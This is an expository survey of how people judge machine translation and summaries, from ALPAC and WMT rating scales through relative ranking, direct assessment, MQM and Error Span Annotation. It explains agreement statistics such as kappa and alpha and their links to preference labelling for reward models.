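# Human Evaluation of Generated Text, from Translation and Summarization Shared Tasks to Preference Labelling

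## What do people judge, and how is their agreement measured?

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a machine has written, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer, and judge how good it is. Researchers have collected such judgements of machine translation since the 1960s, and later of machine summaries, mainly to find out which systems work better. Companies that build language models now collect similar judgements to train the models. In both cases, the value of the data depends on what question the judges answer and how consistently they answer it.

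### Shared tasks and automatic scores

Much of the method comes from shared tasks, in which many teams run their systems on the same test data and judges assess all the outputs in the same way. WMT, a yearly workshop that became a conference in 2016, runs the main one for translation. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes that year's round. The organisers prepared about 3,000 sentences for most language pairs and added 36 anonymised online systems to the 102 submitted by 24 institutions. People from 33 research groups then spent about 39 days of combined working time ranking the outputs. By 2025 the task covered 30 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For summaries, the US standards agency NIST ran two comparable series,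 DUC from 2001 to 2007 and TAC from 2008.

Judging by hand is slow. Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) estimated that a large manual evaluation on the DUC model would take more than 3,000 hours of work. Developers who change a system every day cannot wait that long, so they rely on automatic scores. The best-known score for translation is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in 2002. BLEU compares the machine's output with one or more reference translations by professional translators. It calculates the share of the output's words that also occur in a reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then lowers the score if the output is shorter than the references. A word counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in a single reference. Without this limit, an output consisting of "the" seven times would score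 7 out of 7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat", instead of 2 out of 7. The basic version of ROUGE, Lin's family of scores for summaries, instead measures the share of the reference summaries' word sequences that the machine's summary contains.

Neither ROUGE nor BLEU measures meaning. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE score on two-word sequences, since each shares only "the gunman" with the reference. BLEU has the same weakness. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes an 18-token translation whose pieces can be shuffled in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score.

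They also found a case where this mattered. In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among candidate phrases and editing the result. Among the other six entries, all similar statistical systems, BLEU correlated closely with the judges' ratings of meaning (R² = 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). With the human-assisted entry included, R² fell to 0.14. BLEU seems trustworthy for comparing systems of one type but much less so when a new type arrives, which is when researchers most need to know whether translation has improved. Bojar and colleagues saw something similar in 2016, when systems built on hand-written rules got lower BLEU scores than their human scores would suggest.

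An automatic score is best understood as a prediction of human judgement. Papineni (2002) argued in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that because a sentence can have many correct translations, the gold standard is collective human judgement, and an automatic score should be measured by its correlation with that judgement. WMT still treats human judgement as the standard. The organisers based their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) on automatic scores. They warned that these might favour systems that use such scores to choose among their own candidate outputs, and that the human ranking would replace the preliminary one. The metrics task at WMT (2026) ranks the automatic scores themselves by their correlation with human scores.

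Like these metrics, a reward model scores text in place of people, who could never judge every output. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Finally, they let the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Because the language model is trained on these scores, a bad reward model changes its behavior directly, while a bad BLEU score misleads a researcher, who may notice the problem.

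### One output or several

In a pointwise judgement, a person assesses one output by itself. Judges in NIST's translation evaluations, for example, scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency (how well formed the English was) and again from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the reference translation's meaning it conveyed). A comparative judgement assesses outputs relative to one another. Under the official WMT protocol in 2016, judges ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed. Each ranking of five translations yields ten pairwise comparisons.

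A comparative judgement does not show absolute quality, since the best of five translations may still be a bad one. Pointwise judgements do, but they also depend on how each judge tends to use the scale. Papineni and colleagues found, as they expected, that some of their judges were more lenient than others, so they compared each judge's marks only with that judge's other marks for the same sentence.

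The name "Likert scale" causes confusion here, because researchers use it for both types of judgement. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, has in mind the ordered scale on which a person rates one item. Lambert means a scale on which a person looks at two answers and records which is better and by how much. Both can run from 1 to 5:

| Mark | Rating scale (one answer) | Preference-strength scale (answers A and B) |
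|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very poor | A much better |
| 2 | Poor | A better |
| 3 | Okay | Tie |
| 4 | Good | B better |
| 5 | Excellent | B much better |

A 4 on the rating scale means that the answer is good, but a 4 on the preference-strength scale means only that B is better than A, and both may be terrible. Some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale for the comparison, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Developers often discard the strength and train the reward model only on which answer was preferred.

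### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. Researchers measure inter-annotator agreement by comparing different judges' answers, and intra-annotator agreement by showing one judge the same items twice.

Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. The usual remedy is kappa:

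κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Kappa is (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the judges' raw agreement and P(E) is the agreement expected by chance. It measures the judges' agreement above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

With k equally likely answers, two random judges agree on one item in k. So if two judges agree on 60 items out of 100, kappa depends on how many answers they could choose from:

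| Possible answers | Example | P(E) | κ at 60% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A or B is better | 0.50 | (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20 |
| 3 | A, B or a tie | 0.33 | (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.40 |
| 5 | A rating from 1 to 5 | 0.20 | (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.50 |

Real judges do not use all answers equally often, and this can affect chance agreement more than the number of answers does. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describes a case where 95% of items fall in one category and 5% in the other. Two judges who label at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so 90% raw agreement on such data is slightly below chance. Assuming that all answers are equally likely also lets a researcher inflate the coefficient by adding answers that nobody picks.

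Researchers normally estimate P(E), the agreement expected by chance, from the judges' answers. Cohen's kappa, the original version, uses each judge's own answer frequencies, while Fleiss's kappa pools all the judges' answers. Bojar and colleagues squared the overall frequency of each of the three outcomes (A better, B better, tie) and added the squares. These versions usually give similar results, but a value labelled only "kappa" could come from any of them.

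Conventions differ on how much agreement is enough, so the same value can pass under one and fail under another. WMT's organisers have used a common set of labels in which 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". People who build linguistic datasets are stricter. According to *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017), they have mostly settled on 0.8 as the mark of reliable data, though they accept somewhat lower values in some circumstances.

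### Near misses and continuous scores

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 and a 1 against a 5 as equal disagreements. Weighted kappa corrects this by setting a penalty for each pair of answers. On a five-point scale, the penalty for a one-point difference is a quarter of the maximum with linear weights and a sixteenth with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and an in-between category called checks. They agree on 88, which gives an ordinary kappa of about 0.80. Six of the disagreements are between statement and request, with a penalty of 1 each, and six are between request and check, with a penalty of 0.5 each. Observed disagreement is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.09, expected disagreement is 0.49, and weighted kappa is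 1 − 0.09/0.49, or about 0.82.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), but suits a wider range of data. It works for any number of judges, even when some have skipped items. The researcher chooses a distance between answers, such as 0 or 1 for plain categories or the squared difference for numbers. Expected disagreement is calculated from all the judges' answers pooled together. On the utterances above, alpha is also about 0.82. However, different distances give different alphas for the same data, and the result is hard to interpret when no distance is the natural choice.

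A single coefficient can also hide low agreement on part of the data. Artstein describes four people who rated the coherence of a dialogue character's replies from 1 to 5, with an overall alpha of 0.79. Alpha was also 0.79 for replies that answered a question directly, but it was 0.10, hardly better than chance, for replies that dodged the question, which made up half the data. The overall figure stayed high because the judges agreed that dodges were less coherent than answers, even though they could not agree on which dodges were worse.

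Counting identical answers is unsuitable for scores from 0 to 100, because two judges with the same opinion might give a translation 71 and 74. Researchers can still use alpha with squared differences, or they can use a correlation coefficient, which shows whether one judge's scores rise and fall with the other's. If one judge gives three outputs 20, 40 and 60 and another gives them 40, 60 and 80, the correlation is 1, although the second judge is 20 points more generous throughout. James therefore warns against reading correlation as agreement in the strict sense. The mean absolute error, here the average gap between the two judges' scores, is 20 and does show this difference. But it can be small even when judges rank outputs in opposite orders. If one judge gives three outputs 88, 90 and 92 and another gives them 92, 90 and 88, the average gap is less than 3 points. Readers therefore need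 both the correlation and the mean absolute error.

### Reliability, validity and the effect of averaging

All these coefficients measure reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement, and not validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) compares a mercury thermometer whose readings vary by 0.1°C with an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and would be just as reliable if its scale had slipped by two degrees and every reading were wrong. Reliability is necessary for validity, because inconsistent judgements cannot all be right, but it is not sufficient. As Artstein and Poesio point out, judges can agree because they share a prejudice.

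Two groups of judges can each be consistent and still answer different questions, as may have happened in the original BLEU experiment. Papineni and colleagues had ten native English speakers and ten bilingual native Chinese speakers rate the same English translations of Chinese sentences. Two of the translators were human, one a native speaker of English and the other a native speaker of neither language. The English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, clearly preferred the native speaker's work. The bilingual group's ratings did not separate the two, which suggested to the researchers that this group paid more attention to meaning. Agreement can mislead in preference data too, because a bias that all the judges share would raise it. Lambert lists a liking for long answers among such biases. Low agreement does not prove that the judges were careless, since the item may be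 ambiguous or their tastes may differ.

A ranking of systems can also be stable when agreement on single items is low, because the ranking is based on averages. If the errors in n judgements are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of their mean is σ/√n. The English speakers in the BLEU experiment rated one machine system 0.114 points above another on the five-point scale. If the difference between a judge's marks for the two systems on one sentence varies by about 1 point around its true average, a single comparison can't reliably show which system is better, because its error is almost nine times the gap. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1, still about as large as the gap. With 400, it is 0.05, less than half the gap. The experiment had roughly this many ratings, and the difference was statistically significant.

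The formula assumes independent errors, so adding more judges does not reduce a bias they all share. Ten people rating the same 50 sentences, as in this experiment, also provide less evidence about a system than 500 ratings of 500 different sentences would, because an unlucky choice of sentences affects every judge's ratings.

Scores that are accurate on average can still be wrong for individual texts. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU to match human judgement only over a whole test set, and expected it to be off on many single sentences. More recently, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models scored whole systems well, but baseline metrics that use a reference translation beat them on individual segments. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so its individual scores need to be accurate.

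## Why did machine translation evaluation move from rating scales to ranking?

In WMT's first large manual evaluation, in 2006, judges rated each translation on two scales from 1 to 5. By 2008 the organisers had dropped both scales and asked judges to rank translations instead. Rating scales were by then about forty years old in this field, but the early ones came with far more guidance than the WMT judges received.

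### Scales before WMT

*Language and Machines* (1966) was a report on computer translation by ALPAC, an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. One of its appendices, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, describes a test that John B. Carroll of Harvard ran with the committee's funding. Because a sentence can read well and still be wrong, Carroll evaluated a translation's intelligibility separately from its fidelity to the original's meaning.

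The intelligibility scale had nine points, each with a written description. A sentence rated 9 reads like ordinary text. At 5, the reader gets the general idea only after considerable study, and at 1, no amount of study helps. Carroll had chosen the descriptions with a psychometric technique meant to make the steps between them feel equal. To judge fidelity, raters read the translation, then the original, and rated how much the original added to what they had understood, so a high rating meant a poor translation. Eighteen of the raters read Russian. The other eighteen did not, and used a careful English translation in place of the original.

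Each rater trained for an hour and rated 144 sentences drawn from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. No rater saw two translations of the same sentence. The raters who didn't know Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Carroll found that raters differed relatively little, but enough that he recommended at least three or four. Average intelligibility and average fidelity were almost perfectly correlated and gave different information for only a few sentences.

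In an early evaluation of its own in 1992, the US research agency ARPA had a panel of professional translators grade machine output on a scale adapted from one the US government used for human translators. ARPA gave this up, according to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994), because it was hard to find enough translators who could spare a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree. The systems also made so many errors, of such unfamiliar kinds, that the organisers had to change the grading limits, which defeated the purpose of borrowing an established scale.

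ARPA replaced the panel with three tests for ordinary English speakers. To measure adequacy, evaluators read a professional translation split into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and rated from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's information they could find in the machine translation. To measure fluency, they rated from 1 to 5 how much each sentence read like good English, without seeing the professional translation. To measure comprehension, they answered six multiple-choice questions about each passage. The tests measured different things. In January 1994, IBM's French–English system, Candide, scored only 0.524 out of 1 for fluency, but evaluators answered 78% of the questions about its translations correctly.

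The thirty evaluators that January received written and spoken instructions, graded examples and a practice text. Their scores still varied significantly with the evaluator and the order of the texts. Evaluators also marked the same passages in all three tests, so a good impression from one test could carry over to the next. For the following round, White and colleagues gave each evaluator different texts in each test.

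The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) then wrote the five-point scales that NIST used and that WMT later took over. LDC's *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002) words them as follows:

| Mark | Adequacy: how much of the reference's meaning the translation expresses | Fluency: how the translation reads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
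| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

Two judges marked each translation. They marked fluency first, then the software showed them the reference and they marked adequacy. LDC told them to spend no more than 30 seconds on average on the two marks together and to record their first reaction. Carroll's scale described most points in a sentence or two, but this one used only a word or two, so each judge had to decide alone where "Most" ended and "Much" began. The one detailed rule, on words left untranslated, still let judges choose from 1 to 3 for fluency and 1 to 4 for adequacy.

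### Judges who used the scales to rank

*Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes WMT's adoption of these scales. The judges, mostly members of the competing teams, received only the scale labels. Unlike LDC, the organisers showed five systems' translations of a sentence together on screen, because they wanted to compare systems and thought this would help judges do so.

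Judges differed widely in generosity, with one giving an average adequacy mark of 2.56 and another 4.13. This made averages for different languages almost meaningless. English–German was the hardest language pair by BLEU, with an average score of 14.01 against 28.33 for English–French, yet its translations got the higher average adequacy mark, 3.65 against 3.16. Koehn and Monz attributed this to different people judging the two languages.

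The marks also depended on which translations appeared together. If one translation was perfect, another slightly flawed and a third worse, a judge would tend to give 5, 4 and 3. If all three were muddled but one was a little better and one a little worse, the marks would tend to be 4, 3 and 2. The 4 in the first group belongs to a far better translation than the 4 in the second. Koehn and Monz therefore subtracted each judge's average mark for a sentence from that judge's marks, so both groups become +1, 0 and −1. The corrected marks can be used to compare systems, but they no longer measure a translation's quality, only how it compared with the others on the screen.

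Almost all the judges said they had trouble keeping to a consistent standard, and almost all wanted to rank translations in future. They also found long sentences nearly impossible to judge. Ranking would not solve this problem, because every translation of a long sentence was muddled somewhere.

### The 2007 comparison

The next year's organisers tested ranking against the scales. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports that more than 100 people took part, including members of the competing teams, other volunteers and a few paid annotators. They spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgements, and nobody judged their own team's system. To measure consistency, the software showed each judge 10% of the items twice and drew 40% of the items from a pool that all judges shared.

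Every judge worked through batches of three tasks. One was to mark fluency and adequacy on the LDC scales, and another was to rank whole translations of a sentence from best to worst. For the third, software picked a phrase of four to fifteen words in the source sentence and highlighted the matching words in each translation, and the judge ranked only the highlighted parts. The organisers called this constituent ranking because the phrases were grammatical units, or constituents, of the sentence. In all three tasks, judges saw up to five translations with the source and a reference.

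| Task | Raw agreement between judges | Kappa between judges | Kappa within one judge | Seconds per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 1 to 5 | 40.0% | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 (with adequacy) |
| Adequacy, 1 to 5 | 38.0% | 0.226 | 0.468 | 26 (with fluency) |
| Sentence ranking | 58.2% | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 |
| Constituent ranking | 69.3% | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 |

For the two rankings, judges agreed if they preferred the same translation in a pair or both called it a tie. Callison-Burch and colleagues set chance agreement at one in three for the rankings and one in five for the scales. They called the agreement of 0.373 on sentence ranking "moderate", but it was only "fair" by the labels they were using. The constituent figures leave out phrases that all the systems translated identically, which judges would always have scored as ties.

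A five-point scale gives judges more ways to disagree than a three-way comparison does. To see how much this mattered, the organisers turned the ratings into comparisons. When the same judge gave two translations of the same sentence a 4 and a 3, they counted a preference for the first, and they counted equal ratings as a tie. Raw agreement on fluency rose from 40% to 52%, but chance agreement also rose, from 20% to 33%, so kappa rose only from 0.250 to 0.281. For adequacy, kappa rose from 0.226 to 0.307. Converting the ratings therefore closed about a quarter of the gap in kappa between fluency and sentence ranking, and a little over half of the gap for adequacy.

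Having fewer answers explains only part of even these shares, because the conversion also removes differences in leniency. A judge who marks everything one point higher still puts the translations in the same order. The rest of the gap must have another cause. Ranking may let judges separate two translations that would both have received a 3, or judges may find it easier to say which translation is better overall than to assess meaning and form separately.

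Speed is a weaker argument for ranking than it seems, because the 26 seconds covered two marks, fluency and adequacy, at 13 seconds each, while the 20 seconds covered one place in a ranking. Ranking saves time only if one judgement can replace two. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that it could, because fluency and adequacy marks were so highly correlated that the distinction between them might not be real. Carroll's averages had shown much the same thing. However, the WMT judges gave both marks on one screen with the reference in view, which LDC's procedure was designed to avoid, so one mark may have influenced the other.

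Callison-Burch and colleagues blamed the low agreement on missing guidelines. Nobody had told judges how to quantify meaning, or how many grammatical errors separated one level of fluency from the next. Many judges had therefore either made up their own rules or used the scales to rank the translations. This diagnosis could equally support writing better guidelines, as Carroll had done, but the experiment did not test that. It showed that ranking was more consistent than rating when judges had almost no instructions. It also did not test whether translations are better judged singly or side by side, because judges saw them side by side in every task.

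Constituent ranking did best on both agreement and speed, but it judged only individual phrases, and a system can translate each phrase well and still join them badly. The software could also use only the phrases it could match in every translation, and these may have been the easier ones.

### Choosing between two translations

The same year, Vilar, Leusch and colleagues tried a simpler task in *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Through Binary System Comparisons* (2007). Seven bilingual judges compared five English–Spanish systems on speeches from the European Parliament. For each pair of systems, each judge looked at 100 sentences and chose the better translation or called the two equal. The researchers deliberately did not define "better". Judges said afterwards that they had normally picked the translation that kept more of the original's information.

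When two judges compared the same pair of translations, they agreed in about 60% of cases, about as often as the WMT judges did when ranking sentences. In another 30%, one judge called a tie and the other chose a winner. They chose opposite winners in the remaining 10%. On the adequacy and fluency scales, by contrast, two judges' scores for the same translation differed by two points or more in nearly a third of cases, and by one point in another third.

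Vilar and colleagues argued that evaluations usually exist to rank systems, so judges should rank them directly. But their binary comparisons and rating scales produced different rankings. In the comparisons, systems A and C were practically level, with 250 wins for A and 247 for C. On the scales, C was clearly better, scoring 3.53 against A's 2.93 for adequacy and 3.31 against 2.46 for fluency. The two methods used different sentences, which may explain some of the difference. One system was statistical and the other rule-based, so judges may also have been trading off different kinds of error. Agreement was higher on the comparisons, but that does not show which result was right.

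### Relative ranking from 2008 to 2016

WMT dropped the fluency and adequacy scales in 2008. In *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) wrote that they did so because the scales were slow and inconsistent. They kept both kinds of ranking and added a task in which judges said whether the translation of a highlighted phrase was acceptable.

The new task complicates the case for ranking, because it was pointwise and judges agreed on it more than on any other task. Kappa between judges was 0.642, compared with 0.506 for ranking the same kind of phrase and 0.367 for ranking sentences. Some of the higher agreement comes from the calculation, which excluded "Not Sure" answers (between 5% and 12.5% of answers, depending on the task). Still, the result suggests that the problem with the LDC scales was at least partly their five vaguely labelled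 levels, and not only that they asked for an absolute judgement.

Sentence ranking, called relative ranking (RR), became the lasting protocol. Its one-line instruction in 2008 was "Rank each whole sentence translation from Best to Worst relative to the other choices", with a note that ties were allowed. It didn't define "Best", so each judge decided how to weigh a lost detail against a clumsy phrase.

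The procedure had changed little by 2016. Bojar and colleagues describe software that chose up to five different translations of a sentence at random and showed them in random order, without the systems' names, below the source and a reference. Judges ranked each translation from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and could skip a sentence only as a last resort, for instance if the text was in the wrong language. The organisers left out sentences longer than 30 words. They converted the ranks into pairwise comparisons and used a method called TrueSkill to order the systems. A batch of three rankings took an average of 5 minutes and 12 seconds, or about 21 seconds per translation, almost the same as in 2007.

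Mean kappas over all language pairs were as follows:

| Year | Between judges | Within one judge | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.407 | Researchers and crowd workers |
| 2013 | 0.260 | 0.479 | Researchers and crowd workers |
| 2014 | 0.367 | 0.522 | Researchers |
| 2015 | 0.405 | 0.595 | Researchers |
| 2016 | 0.357 | 0.529 | Researchers |

Crowd workers do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Agreement was higher in the three years without them, although the systems and some of the languages also changed.

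The 2007 kappa of 0.373 is not directly comparable with the 0.357 of 2016, because the organisers changed how they calculated chance agreement. In 2007 and 2008 they fixed it at 1/3, as if A better, B better and a tie were equally common. By 2016 they were estimating it from the judges' answers. That estimate is 1/3 when the three outcomes are equally common and larger in every other case, which lowers kappa. If 20% of the 2007 comparisons had been ties and the rest had split evenly between A and B, chance agreement would have been 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.20² = 0.36, and the same 58.2% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.35. With 10% ties, it would have given 0.29. The later method could only have lowered the 2007 figure or left it unchanged, so the lower kappa in 2016 need not mean worse agreement.

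Kappa also depends on how different the systems are. For Czech–English, agreement between judges fell from 0.458 in 2015 to 0.244 in 2016. Bojar and colleagues pointed out that the 2016 data included a group of Czech systems of very similar quality, entered for a separate task. Even careful judges will often disagree about how to rank near-identical translations.

The switch also had a drawback, because ranks do not show absolute quality. When Callison-Burch and colleagues tested automatic metrics on single sentences in 2008, they could no longer correlate a metric's scores with human scores across the test set. Instead they counted how often the metric and the judge preferred the same translation of the same sentence. The rankings also could not show whether the 2016 winner translated better than the 2015 winner. To get judgements of absolute quality as well, Bojar and colleagues tried out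 direct assessment in 2016, in which judges score one translation at a time from 0 to 100, alongside the official ranking.

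## Why did translation evaluation return to scores, and then to comparison?

In 2017, WMT replaced relative ranking with direct assessment (DA), in which judges score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. It later had judges mark errors before giving a score, and in 2026 it went back to showing them several translations on one screen.

### One translation and a slider

Yvette Graham and colleagues developed DA in a series of papers, beginning with *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013). In WMT's original version, the judge reads a reference translation and one system's output, then moves a slider to show how far they agree that the output adequately expresses the reference's meaning. The slider has no labelled levels, so judges don't have to choose between saying that a translation conveys "Most" of the meaning and saying that it conveys "Much".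 Some judges still score more generously than others, so Graham's team standardized the scores by expressing each one relative to the average and spread of that judge's scores.

DA restored the absolute measurements that WMT had given up in 2008. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), Graham and colleagues used crowd workers' scores of systems from 2007 and 2012 to estimate that the best systems had improved by an average of 10 points over seven European language pairs. Graham, Baldwin and Mathur (2015) obtained usable scores for single translations by averaging about 15 people's judgements of each. Researchers could then correlate an automatic metric with human scores sentence by sentence.

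DA also scales better. Ten systems make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so as systems are added, a ranking needs many more comparisons or a statistical model to infer the missing ones. With DA, twice as many systems need only twice as many scores. Because judges see each output alone, a weak system cannot gain from appearing beside even weaker ones, a problem Bojar and colleagues had raised in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (2011).

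*Can Machine Translation Systems Be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) repeated an earlier WMT evaluation of Spanish–English and English–Spanish using crowd workers and DA. The system rankings were in line with the original, and DA found more statistically significant differences between systems. The researchers kept only workers whose scores were consistent with their own earlier ones, so they did not need experts to check the work.

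When WMT tried direct assessment beside relative ranking in 2016, the two methods' system scores correlated at above 0.9. But systems that range from poor to good will produce a high correlation even if the methods disagree about the best two or three. Neural systems were then improving fast, and the order of the best few soon mattered most.

### Claims of human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese–English system had reached human parity on news. Bilingual judges had scored its sentences in a version of DA that used the Chinese original instead of a reference translation, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translations.

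*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested the claim by having professional translators choose between the machine's translation and a human one. When the translators judged adequacy on single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, a difference that was not significant. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the machine in 37% and the human in 52%. Both conditions used the same kind of judge and the same question, so the additional text probably caused the change. For example, if a system translates a person's name in two different ways, judges can't see the error in either sentence alone. On fluency, the translators preferred the human version in both conditions.

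*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found two other problems. Part of the Chinese test set was text already translated from English, which tends to be simpler than original Chinese and so easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues used only text first written in Chinese, the evidence pointed against parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and separated human from machine translations more clearly.

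WMT had similar trouble in 2019, when its scores suggested that machines had matched human translators for German–English and English–Russian and beaten them for English–German. Toral's *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports a new evaluation that gave judges more context and replaced some of the less qualified ones. The results still supported parity for English–German, but none of the other claims. In each of these disputes, the main problem was that judges had seen too little text or lacked the skill to notice the remaining errors, rather than DA's slider, so collecting more judgements of the same kind would not have helped.

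### Experts who mark errors

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator highlights each error, assigns it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and marks it as major or minor. The annotator gives no overall score, and a formula converts the marks into penalty points.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used MQM to check WMT's results from 2020. Professional translators annotated the output of ten "systems", some of them human translators, for English–German and for Chinese–English. They worked with the whole document in view. The resulting corpus has more than 100,000 annotated segments, a segment being a sentence or short passage. The weights were:

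| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (the output is too garbled to mark individual errors) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A system's score is its average penalty per segment, so lower is better. The experts' MQM ranking differed substantially from WMT's. The experts ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, while WMT's crowd workers had scored a human translation of the Chinese texts below the leading machine systems. Most automatic metrics agreed with the MQM ranking better than WMT's human scores did. Metrics based on pretrained language models could outperform the crowd workers whose judgements they were meant to predict.

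The experts had also used a more demanding protocol than the crowd. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the protocol, Freitag and colleagues collected simple seven-point ratings from both professionals and crowd workers. The professionals' ratings came closer to the MQM ranking, so much of the crowd's problem seems to have been who was judging, which a better form would not have fixed. This comparison assumes that MQM is right. Its penalties are a convention, and an error that an annotator calls major counts as much as five minor ones.

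### Scores that depended on the other systems

Direct assessment (DA) was meant to make a system's score independent of the other systems being evaluated, but Knowles showed in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (2021) that it did not fully do so. WMT's judges now scored whole documents in order, and each judge saw translations from only some systems. Standardizing the scores treats differences between judges' averages as differences in strictness, but some judges may have seen better translations than others.

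Suppose two judges are equally strict. One scores system A, which averages 80, and a very poor system, which averages 40. This judge's average is 60, so A is 20 points above it. The other judge scores system B, which averages 85, and another good system, which averages 80. This judge's average is 82.5, so B is only 2.5 points above it. After the correction, A ranks above B, although B's translations are better.

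Knowles ran simulations on real WMT data, adding and removing unusually good or bad systems, and found that the order of the remaining systems could change. The difficulty of the documents each judge received could also affect the result. Judges who share a fixed standard need less correction. In 2022, WMT began using DA+SQM for many language pairs. It kept the slider but added written descriptions of quality along it, an idea borrowed from rating scales, and had bilingual judges compare each translation with the source. (SQM stands for Scalar Quality Metric.)

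### Error Span Annotation

MQM needs experts, who are expensive everywhere and hard to find for smaller languages. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a compromise, known as ESA. The judge highlights each error and marks it as major or minor, without choosing a category, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100.

This example applies the methods to one short translation. A German leaflet contains the sentence "Nehmen Sie die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen." The reference translation is "Do not take the tablets before meals." A machine translates the German as "Take the tablets before the eating", with no full stop. The slider scores below are invented, since each judge would choose their own.

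| Method | What the judge records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DA | A position on the slider | 45 out of 100 |
| MQM | Missing "not": major accuracy error (5). "The eating": minor fluency error (1). Missing full stop: minor punctuation error (0.1) | 6.1 penalty points |
| ESA | The same three places, marked major, minor and minor, then a position on the slider | 30 out of 100 |

A second DA judge might give 70 because most of the words match the reference, and the number wouldn't show whether that judge had missed the "not". The ESA judge has to look for errors before scoring, and the marks show what the judge noticed. But no formula connects the marks to the score, so two ESA judges who mark identical errors can still give 30 and 60, whereas MQM's formula would give 6.1 for both.

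Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues tested ESA on English–German output from 12 systems and one human translator. They concluded that ESA matched MQM's quality at a lower cost. The median time was 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM.

WMT adopted ESA the same year. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that no system scored significantly higher than the human translation in 7 of 11 language pairs. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues evaluated 60 systems. Professional annotators used MQM for two of the language pairs that people judged and ESA for the rest. The work took two months and 158 annotators, according to *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a paper on a newer annotation tool.

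### How much time does a judgement need?

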